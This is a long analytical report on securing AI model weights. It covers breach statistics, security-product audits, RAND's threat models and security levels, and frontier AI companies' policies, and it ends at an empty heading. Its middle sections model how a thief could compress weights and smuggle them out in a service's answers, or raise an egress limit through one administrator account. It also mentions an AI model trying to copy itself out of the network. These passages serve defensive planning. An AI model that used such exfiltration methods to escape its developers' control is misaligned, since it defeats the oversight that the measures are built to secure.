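Insurers' records have an advantage over investigators' case files because they also include customers who were not attacked. At-Bay's 2026 report covers more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one customer insured for one year). In 2025, attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of its ransomware claims with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023. Including remote desktop services, which let someone operate an office computer from elsewhere, brings the share to 87%.

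SonicWall, which makes firewalls and VPN gateways for smaller companies, accounted for 55% of the ransomware cases that came through remote access. Fortinet had 17%, WatchGuard 4% and Palo Alto Networks 3%. At-Bay also says that one in three of all ransomware claims started with SonicWall, but Insurance Edge's *At-Bay Report Looks at VPN Ransomware Risks* (2026) gives the figure as 27%. Both are below the 48% implied by the other percentages (55% of the 87% of cases that came through remote access), probably because they include claims where nobody found out how the attacker got in.

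One criminal operation, Akira, produced much of this result. Its ransomware accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims, and 86% of its victims had a SonicWall device. The attackers apparently searched the internet for these devices and attacked their owners. Before July 2025, At-Bay had seen no strong evidence that criminals chose victims by the make of their equipment. SonicWall's 55% therefore reflects one group's choice in one half-year, and another make could easily top the list next time.

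In August 2025 SonicWall linked the campaign to a flaw it had disclosed a year earlier, and said that many victims had moved to newer firewalls without resetting their old passwords. An insurer that records "VPN" as the means of entry may therefore be counting an unpatched flaw, a password that was never reset, or both. Coalition, another cyber insurer, reports exploits and stolen credentials separately in its *Cyber Threat Index 2025*. Stolen credentials were the most common means of entry across its ransomware claims, at 47%, ahead of software exploits at 29%. Firewalls, VPNs and similar devices were the starting point for 58% of its ransomware claims in 2024.

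At-Bay's report recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which At-Bay sells. Every Akira victim that escaped encryption had such monitoring, and none of At-Bay's monitoring customers filed an Akira claim. These results are encouraging, but the report doesn't give the number of monitored companies that Akira attacked, and companies that pay for monitoring may be more careful in other ways.

### Counts without a denominator

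A product can rank first in the table simply because many companies use it. Suppose 50,000 companies use one make of firewall and 100 of them are broken into through it, while 5,000 use another make and 20 of those are broken into through it. The first make has five times as many break-ins but half the rate, 0.2% against 0.4%.

Firewalls and VPN gateways are also exposed to the internet by design, so a fair comparison would be with other internet-facing software. The three most exploited flaws in Mandiant's data were all in internet-facing business software unrelated to security, which suggests that a product's exposure and valuable contents may matter more than its purpose.

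Scrutiny also distorts the counts. Researchers, governments and rival vendors watch security products closely, which makes flaws in them more likely to be found and listed. The lack of monitoring on edge devices hides attacks and so lowers the counts, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

At-Bay comes closest to publishing a true comparison of rates. Its *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) found that customers who ran a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Users of Cisco's and Citrix's VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer it as companies with no VPN that At-Bay could detect. At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is, according to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave*. Coalition had earlier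 found that customers with a certain type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim of any kind in 2023.

Companies that run their own VPN differ from those that don't, so removing the VPN would not necessarily cut the risk by three-quarters. They are probably larger, and in 2024 At-Bay's customers with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than five times as many ransomware claims per company as those with less than $25 million. Size alone could therefore account for much of the difference in risk. Companies with no VPN may also have little on their premises to attack. Comparing companies that run their own VPN with those that use a cloud-based one would be more informative, since both groups need remote access, but the published ratio combines cloud users with companies that have no VPN.

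Two comparisons would help to settle the matter:

- To find out whether attackers prefer security products, someone would need to count break-ins per thousand installations per year, for VPN gateways and for other internet-facing software of similar value, with equally good logs for both.
- To find out whether a product adds risk for its owner, an insurer could follow companies that replace their own gateway with a cloud service, and compare them with companies of the same size and industry that keep theirs.

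At-Bay could attempt the second, because it scans its customers' technology before any incident occurs.

Its figures do allow a rough estimate of the rate, which couldn't be derived from theory. More than 6,500 claims in 100,000 policy years is about 6.5 claims per hundred customers per year. Remote access was the starting point for 24% of cyber claims in 2025, which implies about 1.6 such claims per hundred customers per year. An ordinary American company's yearly chance of some kind of insured loss through remote access therefore seems closer to the 2% in the worked example of security tools than to the 0.2%.

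This estimate mixes several years of claims, includes companies with no gateway, and concerns criminals who want money. A well-run AI company should do better against such criminals but may do worse against a state looking for one particular file. A break-in through the company's gateway would not necessarily reach the weights.

### Software that reads hostile files

Tests avoid the problem of hidden attacks, because the tester picks a product and looks for flaws directly. The best-known tests of antivirus software came from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products. Between 2015 and 2017, team member Tavis Ormandy, sometimes with colleagues, found serious flaws in products from ESET, Kaspersky, Symantec and Microsoft.

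To decide whether a file is dangerous, antivirus software has to open it and interpret its contents, and it does this automatically for every file that arrives. The code that interprets a file format is called a parser. A file contains the length of each of its parts, and a parser that relies on a false length may write data into memory used for something else. In the worst case, the computer then runs the attacker's data as a program, with all the permissions of the antivirus software. An antivirus product contains parsers for hundreds of formats, including obscure ones that few other programs on the machine would open.

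In *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (2016), Ormandy explained that an attacker could compromise a computer running Symantec's software just by emailing its user a file or a link, even if the user opened neither. On Windows, some of the vulnerable code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake gives an attacker complete control. Symantec had also built its parsers partly from open-source code that it had not updated for at least seven years. The danger came from the product's design, but leaving the code unpatched was also a failure of basic security hygiene.

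The vendor can limit the damage by running the parser in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with almost no permissions, so that an attacker who takes over the parser with a malicious file gains very little. Microsoft added this option to its antivirus software in 2018. A separate environment would have limited Trivy's reach at LiteLLM in much the same way.

These audits show that several leading vendors shipped flaws that one skilled person could find. They don't show that antivirus software is worse than other software, because Ormandy looked for flaws in products he suspected, and nobody spent the same effort on a matched set of ordinary programs.

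### Password managers with a hacked server

Makers of cloud password managers, including 1Password, commonly promise that even they can't read their customers' vaults. In *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (2026), Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested what would happen if an attacker took full control of the maker's servers. They built malicious servers and let the genuine apps connect to them.

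The researchers found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane. The mildest let the attacker alter items in one person's vault, and the most serious exposed every vault in an organisation. Most required only routine actions from the customer, such as logging in or opening the vault. The weaknesses were in features such as account recovery, sharing between users and support for older versions of the apps, while the underlying encryption was sound. In several places the app accepted a key or setting from the server without checking that it was genuine.

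The assumption that an attacker has hacked the server is strong, but no longer far-fetched after the 2026 breach of 1Password. A vault design can resist an attacker who steals a copy of the vault and still fail against one who uses the hacked server to answer the app's requests, so a company choosing a password manager should ask about both.

### When AI finds the flaws

Until recently, audits like these were rare because few people had the skill and patience for them, but AI has changed that. In January 2026 the makers of OpenSSL, the encryption software in many websites and VPN gateways, fixed twelve flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. The most serious was in a parser. In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw that let an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use.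 Human reviewers had missed the flaw for 27 years, although OpenBSD is famous for careful review.

AI also helps attackers. Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with the help of AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw. AI also makes stolen source code more useful, since attackers can use it to search the code for flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 spying campaign, linked by Google to China, that took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. They warn that attackers could use such material to develop new zero-days against those companies' customers. Security companies that have lost private code, including Cloudflare, CrowdSec and 1Password, have to account for this risk.

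The number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later.

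The defender's main problem is now deciding which flaws to fix first and fixing them quickly. No company can treat 100,000 flaws as urgent, nor does it need to, because nearly 99% of them have no known exploitation. CISA's list helps defenders choose, but it includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it, and waiting that long isn't safe when the flaw is in a firewall or identity provider. It makes sense to fix any serious flaw in such a product at once, while flaws in software that outsiders can't reach can wait for the normal patching schedule.

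Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, however. Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* also warns that defenders were falling behind as AI tools sped up discovery, though Tenable sells products for managing flaws and benefits from this concern. The median time to install a fix in 2025 was 43 days, which was already too long. Companies can no longer count on patching internet-facing products in time, so they may need to limit what a compromised device can reach.

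Most criminals have so far used AI for familiar techniques. In Verizon's data, which ended in October 2025, less than 2.5% of the malware that attackers developed with AI's help involved rare techniques. Much has changed since then, and the next edition of Verizon's report may show different results.

### Where counts and tests disagree

Both the statistics and the tests indicate that a program is dangerous when it accepts untrusted data and has broad permissions, and that the mistakes are often elementary. For example, Symantec used seven-year-old code, and some security products on Google's list of zero-days lacked permission checks.

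Antivirus software and password managers did badly in deliberate tests, but most reported break-ins come through firewalls and VPN gateways. This may be partly because antivirus software usually updates itself within hours, while a gateway update is delayed until someone schedules a restart. Criminals also have little reason to build a difficult attack on a parser when an old VPN password still works. Spies may also be attacking antivirus software unnoticed, and neither the tests nor the break-in reports can rule that out.

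Tests also miss much of what the counts record. A laboratory could have found nothing wrong with a fully patched SonicWall firewall, and Akira could still have broken in because the owner had kept the old passwords. A good test result therefore gives an AI company a reason to trust a security product's code, but how well the product protects the company also depends on who holds its passwords, how soon someone installs its updates, and what an intruder could reach from it.

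## Expert threat models of weight theft

Breach statistics have no category for stolen model weights, and product tests don't show who would want to steal them or how they would do it. AI companies therefore have to rely on expert threat models when they plan, and the main ones build on RAND's (2024) report on securing model weights.

### Where the estimates come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

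The researchers then listed attack vectors, the methods a thief could use to get closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Including secret cases adds experience that the public record lacks, though outsiders can't check it.

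The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and brought them together in workshops, so the final scores are closer to a negotiated middle view than to an average of independent guesses.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security. Any step that helps a thief towards the weights counts as a success, even if several more remain. A high score therefore doesn't mean the weights themselves are easy to steal.

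### Thirty-eight methods

The list has 38 methods in nine categories. RAND doesn't group them by route, so the last column is only a rough sorting.

| Category | Methods | Examples | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Unpatched flaws, zero-days | Software flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deception, guessed passwords, exposed keys | Credentials |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate back doors in login and encryption systems | Security tools |
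| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Misconfiguration, less secure copies | Forgotten gaps |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers | Mixed |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | Equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins | Premises |
| Supply chain | 3 | Outside services, borrowed code, vendors with access | Suppliers |
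| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates | People |

Seventeen of the 38 attack vectors run mainly through credentials, security tools, suppliers or people. Five run through people and four through each of the others, counting tampering with machine-learning software as a supplier attack. These categories overlap, since a caller who deceives an employee usually wants a password.

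These counts don't measure risk. Physical access has seven entries, including a military takeover, yet a single exposed password is probably a greater danger to most companies than all seven. A company also can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another, because even excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer.

Some of the experts described a weakness that spans the categories. Even in systems with several layers of encryption, a few people may have "break glass" access, which is emergency permission to reach almost everything, including all the relevant keys. These people may work in operations or in the legal department, and some have little technical training. RAND was particularly concerned about these accounts because they bypass many defences at once.

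### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and matches each class with a security level that should probably stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same five classes.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Main measures added |
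|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Second-factor login, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, tracking of copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with access | Central storage on dedicated machines, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
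| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Output limits and log protection in hardware, attempts to steal the company's own weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

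SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company could have good passwords, promptly updated software and a clean outside security review, and still be exposed to any disgruntled engineer with access to the weights.

The number of layers rises so quickly because of zero-days. An attacker with two of these unknown flaws might get through two layers, but one with fifty could get through many more. RAND expected only states to have that many. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. AI has since made flaws much cheaper to find, so a criminal gang may now have more zero-days than RAND assumed in 2024, and the boundary between SL3 and SL4 may have shifted.

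The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore best read as informed proposals. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community.

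### The reports that followed

Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning SL5 into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their first draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

In the draft, the enclaves for weights sit inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

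The draft requires links between sites to use two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker. A thief would have to defeat both devices, whereas with two monitoring products that can each read the weights, compromising either one is enough.

The draft acknowledges that some problems remain unsolved. It says a private company probably can't vet its staff well enough against a determined state, because it can't use the government's own checks. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider, but has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

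Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to the theft of research ideas, using 20 experts and a list of 44 attack methods. The experts judged that even the weakest class of attacker could use deception or exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software suppliers. The report attributes this mainly to the defender's human and process failures, which fits security companies' incident reports. But the ratings are for stealing ideas, and an exposed password is more likely to lead to a design document than to weights protected by further controls.

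More than 20 experts helped choose and rank the most important work in AI security for *AI Security Priorities*. The top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states. Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh, and the paper explains that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify that anyone meets standards such as RAND's levels. When a company announces that it has reached SL3, outsiders therefore mostly have to take its word for it. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from more auditing. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

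These documents agree on much, but they aren't independent. Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND reports and the agenda. Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, advised on both the 2024 report and the SL5 draft. The agreement between the documents shows that a small group of well-informed people has a settled view, which is useful to know but weaker evidence than several groups reaching the same conclusion separately.

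### Why size matters

An AI company can't revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke a stolen credential. Even after the LastPass breach, customers could change the passwords stored in the copied vaults. Defences against weight theft therefore have to work before a copy leaves the company's systems.

A company can keep model weights in few places, which makes them easier to defend. Their large size also helps, but only if an egress limit restricts how fast data can leave. The claimed theft of four terabytes from Mercor suggests that size is no protection on an ordinary network.

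Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring them out would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, a speed that many home connections reach, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Compressing the file first would reduce these times proportionately.

| Size of the file | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
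| Compressed tenfold | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Compressed a hundredfold | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

A delay of 185 days gives the company many chances to notice the theft. It also makes the stolen weights less valuable, because the company and its rivals will probably have better models by then. This second benefit applies mainly to commercial theft, because a model that can help someone build a dangerous weapon can still do so half a year later.

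### How far a thief could compress the weights

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a file of model weights could get. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can compress the weights much more heavily by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with further training.

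The results were mixed. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gets about 25%. It scored 54.9% after roughly 14-fold compression and repair training, and 48.4% after roughly 28-fold compression. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after only about tenfold compression, though it received a twentieth as much repair training.

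The paper says that model weights can be compressed 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss. The lower figure is roughly what its experiments achieved with the smaller model. The higher figure relies on a model with 70 billion parameters, for which the experiments measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but not how well the model worked afterwards. Larger models may well compress better, as the paper suggests, but the experiments don't establish this. Companies also commonly run models at half or a quarter of their full size already, and a thief who takes one of those files could compress it only by a smaller factor.

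The paper also models a theft from a public AI service. The thief has already broken into the server and smuggles the weights out inside the service's ordinary answers to accounts the thief controls. The time needed, *T*, and the chance of success are:

- *T = Mc / R*
- *Chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ*

Here *M* is the size of the weights, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *R* is the amount of hidden data that gets out each day, and *p* is the daily chance that the company notices. The authors assume a model of 3.6 terabytes, compression to one thirty-second of that, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the largest amount of hidden data they consider plausible, their formulas give these results:

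| What the service sends to users | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |

Compressing the weights makes an otherwise hopeless theft from a text service likely to succeed. Adding images to the service helps the thief even more, because they provide far more data in which to hide the weights.

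The detection rate is the weakest part of the model. The authors chose 0.1% because they expect a careful thief to keep the risk low, but they acknowledge that the figure depends heavily on the situation. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the compressed theft from the text service would succeed only 15% of the time, while the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96% of the time. Monitoring helps much more when a limit on outgoing data has already made the theft slow.

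The model also treats detection as equally likely no matter how fast the thief works. It omits the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which someone might notice.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make a model harder to compress, but it made only a 3–10% difference.
- The company can keep rearranging the numbers in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. The authors found a way for a thief to undo much of this, although recovering a whole model was considerably harder than recovering one layer.
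- A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, can record where and when a particular copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training.

The paper favours the watermark because it takes few resources and is fairly robust, but does not test it against attempts to remove it. The watermark also doesn't prevent theft. To read it, the company would need to obtain the stolen copy, and a government running the model in secret would not provide one. The watermark seems most useful for tracing a leak that has become public.

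### Who can raise the limit

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others thought them both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Their value probably depends on where they are applied. Brown and colleagues assume that a user of a text service receives about 240,000 bits a day. A service with 100 million such users would send out 24 trillion bits a day, enough to transfer a 2-terabyte model in 16 hours. Any limit on the service's total output that was low enough to stop a thief would also block normal use by customers.

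An enclave for internal research can manage with a much lower limit on outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's lengthy reasoning from its answers. They don't give a specific limit because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company fears. The approach works only while the weights are much larger than the output, so better compression of the weights would require a lower limit.

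A tight limit on outbound bandwidth makes the account that can change it extremely valuable to a thief. If the limit is a software setting that one administrator controls, a thief with that administrator's password could raise it from 1 to 100 megabits per second. A transfer that would have taken half a year would then take 44 hours, so one started on Friday evening would finish by Sunday afternoon.

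The thief would still need another way to read the weights. But a company that ranks its accounts by the data they can open might overlook this account, since it may have no access to the weights. It deserves the same protection as an account that can read them. So does any account that can switch off the alarm for unusual traffic or approve an exception.

The best remedy is to enforce output limits in hardware rather than software. RAND calls for this at SL4, as does the SL5 draft, so that the limits hold even if nobody notices the theft. Raising them would then require someone to change the equipment in person, preferably with a colleague watching. This also protects against honest mistakes. Engineers will sometimes have good reasons to want more bandwidth, such as a failed transfer just before a launch, and a temporary increase is easy to forget.

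Hardware shifts some of the risk to other people. Under the SL5 draft, transfers that exceed the limit go on encrypted drives, so the people who carry the drives and hold their keys become targets. But there are few of them, and a thief has to approach them in person.

### Protecting weights while a model runs

Confidential computing protects weights while they are in use, which ordinary encryption can't do. The chip runs the model in a sealed-off area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrators can read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use.

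*CloakLM* points out that current versions of this protection on Nvidia's chips leave the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory. Access rules keep other programs out, but someone with physical access to the chip might still read the memory directly. The SL5 draft adds that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, which is a problem for an AI company that rents its chips in someone else's building. Most services run without the protection because every machine involved has to support it and it makes answers roughly 10–20% slower.

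*CloakLM* presents a software defence that scatters the weights across memory, so that a raw copy of the memory is jumbled. It aims to make theft harder, not impossible, and reports little loss of speed in tests. But the defence doesn't help against an intruder who controls the operating system of the machine running the model. A stolen administrator password could give an intruder that control, so the defence still depends on routine precautions.

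*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical solution, a secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights, do all the computing itself and offer only a very narrow set of functions to the outside. It would have no general-purpose operating system to break into, whereas today's most advanced protection depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. Nobody has built one yet, and researchers would also have to work out how to stop a patient customer from reconstructing the model from its answers.

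All these measures take time, because designers have to include them before a chip goes into production. They also effectively make the manufacturer a security vendor. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who altered the chip at the factory could bypass every other protection.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A sceptic could object that nobody needs to steal weights, because open models are free to download and distillation, training a new model on another model's answers, requires only a customer account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models.

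This objection is correct for many would-be thieves. A company that wants a good, cheap model has little reason to risk a break-in when it can download one legally. RAND agrees that there is no point in guarding copies of a model once its developer has published it. Therefore, probably few people would go to great lengths to steal weights.

But distillation gives the copier less than theft does. Distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues. Distillation also takes resources. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on its final training run, but analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

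The objection is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and no open version exists. The SL5 draft predicts that companies will increasingly use their most valuable models for their own research, especially once the models can do much of that research themselves. The models a state would most want would then also be the hardest to imitate.

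Stealing ideas may be more useful to an attacker than stealing weights. A new training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. Some important ideas are short enough to explain in a phone call, which no egress limit would stop. An idea is useless without the chips and engineers to apply it, but a major state has both. An AI company that put all its security effort into protecting its weights could still lose much of its lead if an employee disclosed its methods.

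### What the estimates can't show

RAND's scores describe how likely an attack is to succeed if someone tries it, not how often anyone tries. A method that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, while a method that always works does no harm if nobody uses it. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but that figure covers all their targets and doesn't show how many of them are AI companies.

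RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because the best attacks stay secret and new methods keep appearing. The scores could also be too high, because people who spend their careers studying attacks may overestimate how often they happen, and some of the experts work for companies that sell protection or would like government help paying for it. The experts also saw one another's views before the scores were final, so their agreement may partly reflect persuasion.

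No one has shown that the levels work as intended, either. It seems very likely that a company at SL3 is harder to steal from than one at SL2, but no study has compared their losses, and too few thefts are known for one to do so. *AI Security Priorities* recommends research on whether companies that score well in security assessments have fewer incidents. That research would be easier to do with ordinary breaches than with stolen weights.

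Realistic exercises could provide some evidence sooner. SL4 requires companies to try to steal their own weights, using both automated tools and human testers. If several companies pooled their results, they could learn how often each method works against real defences and how long the defenders take to notice. The defenders may know about the test, however, which is also a weakness of Bunn's mock attacks on nuclear sites. The exercises also couldn't measure how often real thieves try. To learn that, companies would have to share what they know about actual attempts.

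## What AI companies have promised and what has happened to them

The leading AI companies have published policies on severe risks, which usually cover theft of model weights. The protections they promise fall short of RAND's upper security levels, and outsiders can check very little of what the companies say they do. Several of these companies had break-ins or leaks in 2026. The lapses behind these incidents look much like those at security vendors, but no company has reported losing weights.

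### Which thieves the policies cover

The most specific policy is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which matches dangerous capabilities with security levels based on RAND's. It requires what the company calls level 2+ for a model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. The additions include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who search for intruders around the clock. The framework requires level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. In RAND's scheme, level 4 should stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies.

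Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but doesn't commit to RAND's list of measures. It could therefore say it had reached level 3 without, for example, moving its weights to dedicated machines. This is a fair use of the scale, because RAND offered its lists only as guidance, but outsiders can't tell from the level alone which measures the company has taken.

The company also explains why it stops at 2+ for weapons and cyberattacks. It thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to carry out a major theft. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but expects automated defences and other adaptation to limit the harm. It therefore doubts that stronger security would justify hindering innovation.

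The argument about weapons does not account for the possibility that a skilled thief might sell or publish the weights, giving them to people who could never have stolen them. The argument about hacking depends on how fast defenders adapt. Organisations are already slow to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting, whereas a state could use a stolen model as soon as it had chips ready to run it.

Anthropic has moved from a firm promise to a more conditional one. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*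 separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic recommends that all AI companies adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could stand in for rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. Anthropic said then that it had designed these mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers without state backing. They included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

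The recommendations are strictest for AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. Anthropic thinks companies should then be able to stop even a malicious chief executive, or the engineers with the most access, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats from people and AI models. The logs would help the company notice a theft, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it could prevent one by a state.

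Anthropic's reason for the split is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one careful company paused to improve its protections, less careful ones could take the lead. How well this reasoning applies to weight security depends on how close the competition is. When five companies have similar models, a thief can choose the least protected, and better security at the other four achieves little. But if one company is far ahead, whether anyone can steal a model that good depends largely on that company's security. Anthropic promises that if it clearly has such a lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

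The other two companies also leave themselves room to respond to rivals. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It's reasonable not to spend heavily to guard something a thief could easily get elsewhere. But if every company takes the others as its standard, the least protected one can set the level for all of them, much as the least motivated person does in Varian's weakest-link case.

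OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, gives more detail about measures than about attackers. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and controls access with second-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. It also limits how quickly staff can query the weights through internal interfaces, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing data by default. The framework gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data or the number of copies of the weights, and it doesn't specify which class of attacker these measures should stop.

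Meta and xAI have promised less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition could excuse almost anything. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so protection from theft is irrelevant for those. xAI, now part of SpaceX, set a clearer aim in its own 2025 framework, which was to stop motivated thieves without state backing.

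### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. Each company chooses its own level of protection, but can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its framework. The state can therefore enforce what used to be voluntary promises, though the law may also encourage companies to promise less.

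The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has to state which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code also lists suitable measures:

- a register of every device and location that holds weights
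- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- strong encryption in storage and in transit
- confidential computing, to protect the weights while a model runs.

Signatories may use other measures if these achieve the same objectives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code has clearly shaped what OpenAI publishes. The four headings in OpenAI's table of security measures closely follow those in the code's appendix on security. The table doesn't mention a register of copies, although OpenAI says the table is incomplete. Such a register may be the most useful item in the code, because it would deal with the forgotten copies that RAND accepts even at SL2. It also costs far less than confidential computing.

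California's SB 53 requires a company to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so it probably would not cover a theft by a government that used the model quietly for research. Under the EU code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the loss of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. Neither rule requires the company to tell the public, so a regulator could know about a theft without the public knowing.

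### What outsiders can check

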